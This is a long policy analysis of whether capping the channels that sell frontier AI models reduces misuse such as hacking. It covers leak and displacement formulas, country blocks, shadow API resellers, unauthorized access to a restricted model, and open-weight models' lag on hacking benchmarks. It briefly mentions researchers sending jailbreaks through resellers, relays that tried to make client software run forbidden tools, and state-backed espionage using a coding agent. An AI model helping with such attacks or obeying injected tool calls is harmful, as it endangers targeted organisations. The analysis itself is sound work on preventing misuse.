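The filing requirement applies to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, and isn't designed mainly to stop hackers. The classified US test, by contrast, measures how well a model can hack. The provider of a harmless chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would have to file, while a company selling a version of Heron privately to ten security firms might not, although Heron would be far more useful to the thief. The number of approved services in China is therefore weak evidence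 of how well the country prevents the kinds of misuse that worry Anthropic or the NSA.

The older rules apply to services operating in China, so a foreign developer would presumably have to go through the same process to serve the Chinese public, though some people in China already use foreign models unofficially. Beijing's control over what Chinese companies release abroad is less clear, because the filing requirement covers domestic services. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China and the United States were both tightening control over frontier models, seeking more say over when developers release them and who may use them.

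### Is it like China's tobacco monopoly?

The online essay *Hypothesis* compares the filing system to China's state monopoly on tobacco. It argues that a state can have a monopoly without making the product, as long as it controls who may legally sell it. On this view, Alibaba and Baidu are like rival cigarette brands, which compete within limits that the state imposes on all of them.

The comparison is right about market entry. A company can't offer even an excellent model to the Chinese public without meeting the filing requirement. The essay also points out that both products are dangerous, which gives the state a reason to control who sells them. Cigarettes harm people's health, and AI can produce scams and fake videos.

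The comparison is much weaker on supply. Nearly all of China's cigarettes come from one state-owned company, the China National Tobacco Corporation, and licensed shops have to buy from it. AI developers in China sell directly to their users rather than through a state wholesaler. *Hypothesis* also treats control over prices and revenue as an important part of a monopoly, but the filing rules don't set prices or give the state a share of each sale.

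The author expects the objection that this is just ordinary regulation, and replies that China's system limits distribution to "a small set of approved actors". That claim is hard to reconcile with 868 filed services. China has licensed access points for AI, and a strict regulator can use licences to exclude whoever it likes, but a distribution monopoly would need a single supplier.

China would come closer to the tobacco system if it made every developer sell through one state-owned distributor. The essay mentions China Telecom, one of the country's four state-owned telecom operators, which reportedly told investors in March 2026 that selling AI tokens would be a focus of its business. The company already has the customers, billing systems and network to do this. But so far it is one seller among many, and developers can still reach the public without it.

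## How could fewer channels reduce misuse, and when would they only move it?

China allows hundreds of AI services, while the hypothetical Dutch health agency would be the only supplier in its country. A thief might have less success against the agency because fewer outlets mean fewer places that can leak, inspectors can spend longer on each one, the outlets have less reason to compete by being lax, and access may be harder to get. The formulas below use invented inputs and only illustrate how this works, because nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI.

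### Fewer outlets that can leak

An outlet leaks when someone who shouldn't have the model gets it there, for example by buying an employee's login or copying the weights. Suppose every outlet has the same probability p of leaking in a given year, and a leak at one outlet doesn't make a leak at another any more likely. Each outlet then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year safely. With n outlets, the chance of at least one leak is:

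1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, this comes to about 10% for five outlets and 64% for fifty.

The difference matters most if the outlets hold the weights, because a single leak could then release them permanently if the thief posts a copy online. If thieves steal logins instead, the harm also depends on how many accounts each outlet holds. Suppose Heron has a million customers, spread equally across its outlets, and a leak exposes every account at one outlet. Fifty outlets would average one leak a year, exposing 20,000 accounts each time. Five outlets would average one leak every ten years, exposing 200,000. The long-run average is 20,000 accounts a year either way.

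One large leak could still do more damage than ten small ones. A thief with stolen accounts at a large outlet can hide among more legitimate traffic, and closing the outlet to stop him would cut off a fifth of all customers instead of a fiftieth.

A regulator can also try to lower p, the yearly risk at each outlet, instead of n, the number of outlets. Fifty outlets with a yearly risk of 0.2% each have about the same combined risk as five outlets at 2%. Real outlets would also differ in risk. If 49 of them have a risk of 0.1% and one careless reseller has a risk of 20%, the combined risk is about 24%. Closing the reseller reduces it to about 5%, while closing forty of the careful outlets leaves it above 20%. A cap that closed most of the outlets could therefore reduce the combined risk very little if it left the riskiest one open.

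The formula also assumes that outlets fail independently, which they often won't. Many run on the same few clouds, and a trick that gets past Fable's filters at one outlet will probably work at the others. If leaks came only from a flaw that all outlets shared, fifty outlets would be no more likely to have a leak than five, but a leak would affect all of them.

Illegal online services that look separate can depend on the same few suppliers. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied "booters", websites that rent out attacks which knock a victim offline by flooding it with traffic. Some booters resold the capacity of larger ones. At sites that police had seized, ten suppliers received 97% of the automated requests for attacks. Counting websites would therefore overstate the number of independent sellers, just as counting registered applications does in China.

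### More scrutiny for each outlet

Suppose a regulator can carry out 100 days of inspections a year. If there were fifty outlets, each would get two days. If there were five, each would get twenty, which might be long enough to test the login system and interview the staff. But each of the five would have ten times as many customers, so the inspectors would have no more time per customer. Fewer outlets therefore help most with things that each outlet has only one of, such as a secure store for the weights, and less with suspicious requests, which increase with traffic.

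A larger outlet also sees more of what each customer does. If the thief who asks about four hundred companies' login pages in a week spreads his requests evenly over fifty outlets, each sees only eight and may notice nothing. With two outlets, each sees two hundred. The fifty outlets could also catch him by pooling their records, but they would have to share customer information with competitors.

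### Less competition to be lax

Outlets may compete for customers by asking fewer questions. An honest hospital also dislikes waiting for approval and having its requests refused, so a lax outlet attracts good customers as well as bad ones.

Something similar happened with car emissions tests in New York, where the state licenses private garages to do the testing and drivers want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, and new garages were more lenient than established ones. The study also cites theoretical work suggesting that a monopoly can be less corrupt than two rivals.

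If AI outlets behaved like these garages, cutting their number from fifty to ten might change little, because ten competitors would still be enough to keep up the pressure to be lenient. But AI companies, unlike the garages, can compete on price, so they may feel less need to compete on leniency. A similar pattern does appear among US pharmacies. *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic* (Janssen and Zhang, 2023) found that independent pharmacies dispensed 39.1% more opioids than chains, and attributed the gap to competitive pressure and to whether pharmacists own the pharmacy.

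### Inconvenience

Closing shops can reduce sales because some people won't travel further to buy. This works much less well for software. If a regulator closed 49 of Heron's 50 outlets, the thief would only have to type a different web address, and the last outlet could serve the whole country if it had enough chips. An official list of lawful outlets might also help him find it faster.

A cap on channels could cause a shortage if the remaining channels didn't have enough chips. Prices or queues would then decide who got access, and a thief with a stolen credit card may care less about the price than a hospital does. So a cap without checks on buyers may exclude nobody, or mostly people with small budgets.

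Online, inconvenience deters misuse only if every customer faces it, as with a photo check or a week's wait. Whether they do depends on the rules for admitting customers, and fifty outlets can apply the same rules as five.

### Where does the blocked misuse go?

Suppose the outlets do turn the thief away. He may give up or find a substitute, which could be better or worse for the public than what he was using before. Three numbers describe the result:

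- b, the share of misuse that the limit blocks
- d, the share of blocked misuse that moves somewhere else
- r, how harmful the moved misuse is compared with the original

The net reduction in harm is:

b(1 − dr)

Suppose criminals use Heron for 1,000 equally harmful attacks a year, and a new limit blocks 80% of them.

| | Weaker substitute (d = 0.6, r = 0.5) | More harmful substitute (d = 0.9, r = 1.2) |
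|---|---|---|
| Attacks that still use Heron | 200 | 200 |
| Blocked attacks | 800 | 800 |
| Blocked attacks that move | 480 | 720 |
| Harm from these, in Heron attacks | 240 | 864 |
| Total harm, in Heron attacks | 440 | 1,064 |
| Change | 56% fall | 6.4% rise |

The limit makes things worse only if dr is greater than 1. This can't happen if the substitute is less harmful than Heron, because at most all of the blocked misuse can move to it. A stricter limit raises b, which makes the overall effect larger but can't change its direction, so tightening a limit that is already doing harm will do more harm.

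If a cap leaves outlets that will accept the thief, b is close to zero and the other two numbers hardly matter.

The substitute could be less harmful because it is less capable, like the shadow resellers' version of Gemini that got most of its medical questions wrong. It could also be more harmful because nobody monitors its use. A licensed outlet might notice the thief after his tenth attack and close his account, but if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he can continue.

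Not everyone can make that move. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This suggests that d is higher for a criminal gang than for someone working alone.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the effect of restricting AI depends on what people can use instead. If a state restricts AI without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is minimal. If it also offers subsidised access through monitored clouds, he expects more of them to stay where someone can audit what they do.

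Gomes cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that bans don't stop all use, but not how much use there would have been without them. Most of these employees were presumably just trying to do their jobs, and a subsidised service might bring them back to permitted tools. Gomes accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would still leave, and this group would include the thief.

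### What criminologists have found

Crime that is prevented in one place does not always move to another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make particular crimes harder to commit. It found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 observations. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was smaller on average than the original reduction.

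In another 27% of observations, crime also decreased outside the area or group the project covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For AI, this would happen if the thief heard about new checks at one outlet, assumed every outlet now reported to the police, and gave up. The d in the formula would then be negative.

Most of this research looks for crime that moves a short distance, so it might miss burglars who go to another city. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also concludes that displacement is not common.

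These findings are good reason not to assume that d is 1, but d may be higher for AI than they suggest. A burglar who gives up on one street has to learn which houses on the next street are empty and how to get away, whereas someone who loses access to one model can often put the same request to another within minutes. Changing models is also a change of tools, and researchers know much less about criminals who change tools than about those who change location.

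Online crime offers a closer comparison. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) followed Bitcoin payments after 24 sudden closures of dark-web markets, hidden websites that sell things like drugs and stolen credit cards. Within five days, the number of users trading on another market had reached 85% of the number who would normally have returned. Total trade recovered in nine days on average.

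The typical user who moved had also traded about ten times as much as the typical user who didn't, so counting the people who move can understate d. If half of Heron's abusers move after a limit, and each does ten times as much damage as each one who quits, about 91% of the damage moves with them. A regulator who counted people would put d at 0.5 instead of about 0.91 and think the policy was working much better than it was.

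The booters' customers were less committed. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites returned under new addresses, usually within about a day, but Vu and colleagues found they had lost 80–90% of their traffic. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had minimal effect on attacks, and every booter came back.

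So inconvenience can deter online customers, at least for a few weeks and if they have little skill. The booters' owners also got faster at reopening their sites. In both cases the sellers were illegal, so closing a site left no lawful alternative, whereas a channel cap would leave some lawful outlets open.

### Buying time

An effective limit on channels may stop working once a model as good as Heron is freely available. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even though training the very best model keeps getting more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years.

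This is a problem for rules that cover only the strongest models. The thief needs only a model that can get past the hospital's login page, not the best one available. Once newer models overtook Heron, the rules might stop covering it, even though it would be as good at hacking as before. If the rules kept covering every model as capable as Heron, they would have to cover more and cheaper models every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until ordinary soil contained enough.

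She suggests that society use the time before a dangerous ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" to prepare for it. For example, suppose that 1,000 hospitals have a flaw that Heron can exploit, and that a gang would rob all of them if it could. Suppose also that a limit keeps Heron away from the gang for ten months, until a free equivalent appears.

| Hospitals repaired each month | Hospitals still exposed after ten months |
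|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 900 |
| 80 | 200 |

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. The limit prevents 800 robberies if the hospitals fix 80 systems a month, but it only postpones the robberies if nobody repairs anything. A limit that also keeps Heron away from the hospitals could slow the repairs.

Toner's examples of useful preparation include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the newest models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She thinks delaying a model's spread somewhat and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier could each provide more time to prepare. She admits that the time may still be too short, because several threats could arrive at once or a new technique could suddenly make the models people already have much better at hacking.

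Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also favour more adaptation, because limits on who gets AI become less feasible as more companies learn to build it, and because such limits also block beneficial uses. A temporary limit can still be useful, but someone should decide in advance how to use the time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which supports giving defenders better access than attackers, says that any particular level of access is difficult to justify without detailed models of the threats. For example, a regulator who doesn't know how fast hospitals can repair their systems can't judge whether gaining ten months is worth the drawbacks of a limit.

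### Guarding a physical step

The state could also leave the AI channels alone and guard something else an attacker needs. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might get instructions from a model, but would also need equipment and materials, often including DNA, which specialist companies make to order. These companies can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and ask who the customer is. Toner includes such screening among her examples of how to prepare.

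The main attraction of screening DNA orders is that it works whichever model the attacker used. If he moved from Heron to a shadow reseller and then to an open-weight model, he would still have to order the DNA, unless he could make it himself. Making a virus also takes time, so the police may be able to act after a suspicious order. But he could look for a DNA company that doesn't screen orders, so the displacement formula applies here too.

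The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, enforcing those controls has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and sometimes military confrontation.

Hacking has no comparable step, since the thief needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. The closest equivalents are at the victim's end, such as repairing the login page or making it harder to profit from stolen data. In this respect, the case for limiting AI channels is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although a successful biological attack could do far more harm.

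### Who has the data?

To estimate b and d, researchers would need to follow misuse across several companies, including some that have no wish to be studied.

| Quantity | Useful data | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, misuse blocked | Flagged requests, bans and rejected applications before and after a limit | Developers, cloud hosts and other outlets | Some of the people rejected are honest |
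| d, blocked misuse that moves | The same attackers or methods appearing elsewhere; payments to unlicensed sellers | Other AI companies, resellers, payment companies, police | No logs from models on private computers |
| r, relative harm | Damage per attack through each channel; tests of the substitutes | Victims, insurers, police, government testers | Victims rarely know which model an attacker used |
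| Channelisation | Licensed and unlicensed use | Outlets for licensed use; nobody for the total | Unlicensed use is mostly hidden |

Researchers can sometimes infer misuse from the sales lost when a seller closes. Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025), in *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion*, reasoned that when a US pharmacy closes, genuine patients can easily go to another one nearby, while people who misuse opioids can't. Any lost sales that other pharmacies don't make up are therefore a rough measure of misuse. The same study used a model to estimate that if authorities closed the ten worst pharmacies in each county, the black market would offset over a third of the fall in misuse through pharmacies, possibly with more dangerous drugs.

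A regulator could try this with AI by closing one careless reseller and measuring how much of its traffic moved to other licensed outlets. The estimate would be rougher than for opioids, because an honest programmer who loses a reseller may switch to an open-weight model instead of registering with another outlet.

Channelisation is the share of all use that passes through licensed channels, so calculating it requires a figure for total use, which nobody has. Suppose licensed outlets handle 90 million requests a month and unlicensed ones handle 10 million, so channelisation is 90%. A new cap then reduces licensed use to 70 million. If the other 20 million requests move to unlicensed sellers, channelisation falls to 70%. If those users stop using AI instead, it falls only to 87.5%. The licensed outlets would lose the same 20 million requests in both cases, so the regulator couldn't tell from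 their records alone which had happened.

Surveys and download counts could help estimate use outside licensed channels, but people download models they never use, and people who steal models don't answer surveys honestly. Even if channelisation were 99%, the remaining 1% could include every serious attacker, so a regulator would want a separate estimate of misuse.

Measuring the effect of a limit would also require misuse figures from before it began. Vu and colleagues could measure the effect of the booter seizures partly because they had recorded the sites' own attack counts every week beforehand. For AI, a state could require outlets to report misuse in a common format for a year before it closed any of them.

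## What happened when access to AI services was cut off or narrowed?

Governments and developers have cut people off from AI services several times since 2023, and researchers have studied what some of those people did next. The two most detailed studies cover programmers and scientists doing their normal work during ChatGPT's first year or so. Evidence about misuse is more recent and much patchier, and a lot of it comes from Anthropic.

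### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. The block came suddenly and applied only to Italy, so economists could compare Italians with similar people in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to track more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ban and four after it. A change in activity seen only among the Italian users would probably be due to the ban.

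Overall, Italian programmers produced about as much as before, and the quality of their work didn't change significantly. But they closed fewer issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and other tasks). The chance that a programmer closed an issue on a given day fell by almost a third, though it averaged only about 1.4%.

Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with faults they couldn't recognise, though it may simply have distracted them. The effect shrank later in the week. To check that it wasn't a normal pattern before Easter, they repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022 and found nothing similar.

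An earlier version of the study, since replaced by the 2024 paper, had a more dramatic result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two working days. Output here meant the chance that a user released a new version of some software, and the figure covered only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these users released something on an ordinary day, and the ban roughly halved this share. Broader measures of their output didn't change significantly, and the ban had no clear effect on users who listed no organisation. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

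These results disagree partly because the studies measured different things, and chance can strongly affect a few days of data. None of the studies found a large and lasting loss. However, ChatGPT was much worse at programming in 2023 than current models are, so a similar ban today could harm programmers more.

Many Italians also seem to have got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs, services that can hide where a user is, were 52 points above this estimate on a 100-point scale. The gap faded over the next three days. Use of the less visible part of Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, was about 9% higher over the week, while use of the ordinary part barely changed. These figures don't show how many people then opened ChatGPT. *Beyond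 Code* reports that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted the ban.

In this kind of data, programmers who get around the block still count as blocked, so the studies may underestimate the harm from losing ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* looked only at the first week to limit this problem. For a regulator, though, the lower estimate is more useful because it includes the people the block failed to stop.

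Others could have obeyed the ban and switched to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which all remained legal in Italy. The ban closed one service and left its competitors open, much as a channel cap would. The GitHub records do not show how many programmers switched, bypassed the block or went without AI tools.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. A hospital security team that follows such rules would lose access under a similar ban, while a thief could get around the ban by using those tools on his own laptop.

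### Scientists in blocked countries

OpenAI does not let people in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries use ChatGPT. Early on, anyone opening an account needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country. China also restricts the service.

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions worked on scientists. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish the abstracts, or opening summaries, of thousands of scientific papers from before its release, and trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the program on preprints, which are papers scientists post online before journal publication. The main comparison covers about 78,000 preprints posted after ChatGPT came out.

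By the program's estimate, scientists had used ChatGPT on about 22% of preprints from China by August 2023, compared with 11% of those from countries with legal access. The table compares estimated use in all the blocked countries, as a group, with use elsewhere.

| Field | First two months after launch | Launch to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 percentage points higher |
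| Computing, mathematics, physics and related fields | 2.1 points lower, which could be chance | 2.2 points higher |

The first two months are the cleanest test because ChatGPT had no major public competitor yet. Even then, scientists in blocked countries did not use it significantly less. Some may have used other models later, but most American alternatives had the same restrictions, and the first major Chinese chatbot didn't open to the general public until the end of August 2023.

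The study shows that blocking ChatGPT didn't keep use low, but it doesn't show that the block made scientists use it more, or how much use the block prevented. Chinese biologists who have to publish in English have more reason to want help with their writing than British biologists do, so use in China might have been even higher without the block. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this difference by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found no less use in the blocked ones. But more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so this is mostly a comparison between China and its neighbours, which differ in many other ways.

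The program also measures polished abstracts, not visits to ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, although these errors were no more common for the blocked countries. Scientists may also be unusually good at finding workarounds, or unusually keen to find them. Bao and colleagues note that a market in accounts and intermediaries developed quickly after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI kept detecting traffic from China and took further steps to block it in July 2024.

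### Would a thief behave like a scientist?

Both studies measured ordinary use, by Italian programmers who wanted to finish their work and Chinese scientists who wanted clearer English. Neither study examined whether anyone was trying to cause harm.

If people will get round a location-based block to polish an abstract, a determined thief will probably do the same to rob a hospital. But the percentages can't be applied to would-be hackers. Someone vaguely curious about hacking might give up at the first obstacle, and a criminal may worry more than a biologist about leaving a payment record.

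The blocks also checked only people's apparent locations. The biologist didn't have to prove who she was, show her employer's registration or explain what she wanted to do, all of which Anthropic requires of applicants for its Red Team Access. So the studies are fairly good evidence about blocking whole countries, but much weaker evidence about licensed outlets that check each customer.

### When Fable 5 went offline

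The US export controls took Fable 5 offline on every channel worldwide from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The effect on users is harder to study than in Italy's earlier closure of one service, because there was no unaffected country to compare them with.

Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so most customers had not had time to depend on it. Many probably went back to what they had used the week before. The controls didn't cover Anthropic's older models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale.

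A reseller that carries many models, such as OpenRouter, could check this by using its records to see which models the customers who had tried Fable used from 13 June. A jump in their requests to GPT-5.5 would show that they had switched developers, and a fall in their total requests would show that some of the work had stopped. Data from the first two weeks would be easier to interpret than later data, because some customers got access to Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

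Even good traffic data would say little about the thief. His requests would look like anyone else's unless somebody read them.

### Buying from someone else

People who can't buy from a developer can often buy from a reseller. ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* reported that, as of April 2025, the most popular seller in this market had made more than 50,000 sales, including about 7,000 repeat purchases. Reviews suggested that many of the buyers had a background in computing.

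Zhang and colleagues, who identified the 17 shadow APIs, provide a rare estimate of how widely such sellers are used. Among papers accepted by two large AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 whose published code used a language model through an API. The code for 21 of these (about 23%) used at least one shadow API. The other 77% used none, which is close to a measure of channelisation for this group of users. But the estimate counts projects instead of requests, and includes only researchers who published their code.

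Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the team finished its paper. Their customers could move to one of the other 13, so the use may have continued. Eleven of the 17 ran on the same family of free software, so a closed service may be easy to replace.

The thief might get less help from such a seller than from the developer. Zhang and colleagues used known jailbreaks to send harmful requests to the official services and to three of the sellers, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google but about 0.67 through the sellers. But with a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one seller (0.04) than through OpenAI (0.02), though both scores were very low.

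The Gemini result alone would put r in the displacement formula below 1, meaning that the misuse does less harm after it moves. But the scores cover single answers, not what the thief could do over several months without the developer watching.

Buyers of newer models face similar uncertainty. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, services that pass a customer's requests on to a developer's model, with or without the developer's authorisation. They asked the relays questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 normally gets right and cheaper models often get wrong, and compared the answers with those from the official services.

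Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. At the worst relay, Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right, while the official version got all of them right. If price made no difference, a gap this large between the two price groups would still appear about 7% of the time. The team also didn't choose the relays at random, so this is only weak evidence that cheaper relays are more likely to give different results.

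A relay that passes the test may still be cheating. Wu and colleagues simulated one that answered a quarter of its Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and the test caught it only 4% of the time. A relay could also overbill even if its answers were right. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and account balances confirmed that at least one charged for the extra. Four relays also tried to make the user's software run tools that the request had forbidden, although none did so when the team repeated the test.

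These risks affect honest customers as well as thieves, and some of them might return to official channels if they knew. Neither study followed customers before and after a restriction, so they can't show how many buyers used relays because a developer had turned them away. Some people use relays because they are cheaper or accept more convenient payment methods. Wu and colleagues sent all their own requests from the United States, where both official services are sold.

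### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more tightly than any of these services. In late April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had been using the model continuously since its release and still had access. One member was an outside contractor for Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group was small and got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

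Anthropic confirmed only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through the systems of one of its vendors. It said it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

If the report is right, outsiders reached Mythos in less than a day, even though only a short list of customers was meant to have access. The weak point was a supplier to Anthropic, and a regulator who inspected only the official outlets would have missed it. In the formula for leaks, n would have to count every vendor whose staff can reach the model, as well as the outlets that sell it.

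The damage was still easier to limit than a theft of the weights would have been, because Anthropic could lock these people out once it found them. But according to Bloomberg, they had already had access for about two weeks. People who do nothing obviously harmful and come in through a trusted company's systems may be especially hard to detect with automatic monitoring.

### Misuse that stayed in view

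Some attackers stay on the developer's own service. Anthropic said in a February 2026 report on distillation that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had broken its regional restrictions and terms of service. They averaged almost 700 exchanges with Claude per fraudulent account. The regional block didn't keep them out, but because they were still sending their requests to Claude, Anthropic could link the accounts and count the exchanges.

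In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool, to attack about thirty organisations, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, banned the accounts as it identified them, and warned the affected organisations.

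If the spies had used a downloaded model instead, the victims might have found out much later or not at all. But monitoring didn't protect the organisations the group had already broken into, and some attackers will do all their damage before anyone notices a pattern.

These two cases give little support for capping the number of channels. The laboratories and the spies both used Anthropic's own products, and a state would probably make a developer's own service one of the last outlets it closed. Better identity checks and faster detection on those products would have hindered both groups more than closing a cloud host or a reseller.

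A company's report of its own detections doesn't measure what the company missed. Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but the true number could have been slightly or many times higher. A higher count next year could reflect more fraud or better detection. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and the public learned about the Mythos incident from journalists.

A developer could estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses by hiring testers to open accounts that behave like fraudulent ones. Suppose its filters caught 60 out of 100 test accounts. If real fraudsters were equally easy to catch, 24,000 detections would imply about 40,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Real fraudsters have probably had more practice than the testers, so the true total would be higher.

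## Do open-weight models defeat limits on channels?

Anthropic could count fraudulent accounts because their requests went through services it could monitor, but a thief with a downloaded model has no account. If anyone could download a model as good as Heron, a thief able to run it would still have what he needed even if the state closed every outlet except the Dutch health agency. In the displacement formula, nearly all the blocked misuse by such thieves would move to the downloaded model (d close to 1) and do at least as much harm as before (r of 1 or more), so the limit would achieve little or nothing against them, or make things worse.

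In October 2026, the best open-weight model was still about six months behind the best closed models at hacking. A limit on channels can keep the newest abilities from thieves for roughly that long.

### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. These scores are imprecise. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159 that includes GPT-5.5's score.

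Hacking skill matters more to the thief than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginners' exercises to work for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

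AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

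| Measurement | What it covers | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

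AISI matched these models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warned that open models might not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. The Decoder reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit, one that lets the attacker run any code, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading US models did so on 20 tasks.

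Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, close to CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Z.ai ran its own test, and its set-up also scored GLM-5.2 slightly higher than CAISI's did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead by then, at 76.5%. The October edition of Epoch AI's hacking index, summarised in *Open-weight models*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

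Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months through further training alone. The company reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. The average lag behind closed models is therefore a poor guide to when the next open-weight model will catch up. Limits on channels might lengthen the lag if they stopped rival laboratories from distilling closed models, but nobody has measured how much of open-weight models' progress depends on distillation.

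### What can defenders fix in four months?

Suppose approved defenders get Heron on 1 March, and anyone can download an equally good model on 1 July. The defenders don't have the whole four months to look for flaws, because they first need access and their users must install the repairs before July:

time to spare = lag − (time to get access + time to find and repair flaws + time to install the repairs)

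The inputs below are invented.

| System | Access | Repair | Installation | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 0 months | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months to spare | 5 months to spare |
| Hospital's own booking system | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | Exposed for 1 month | 2 months to spare |
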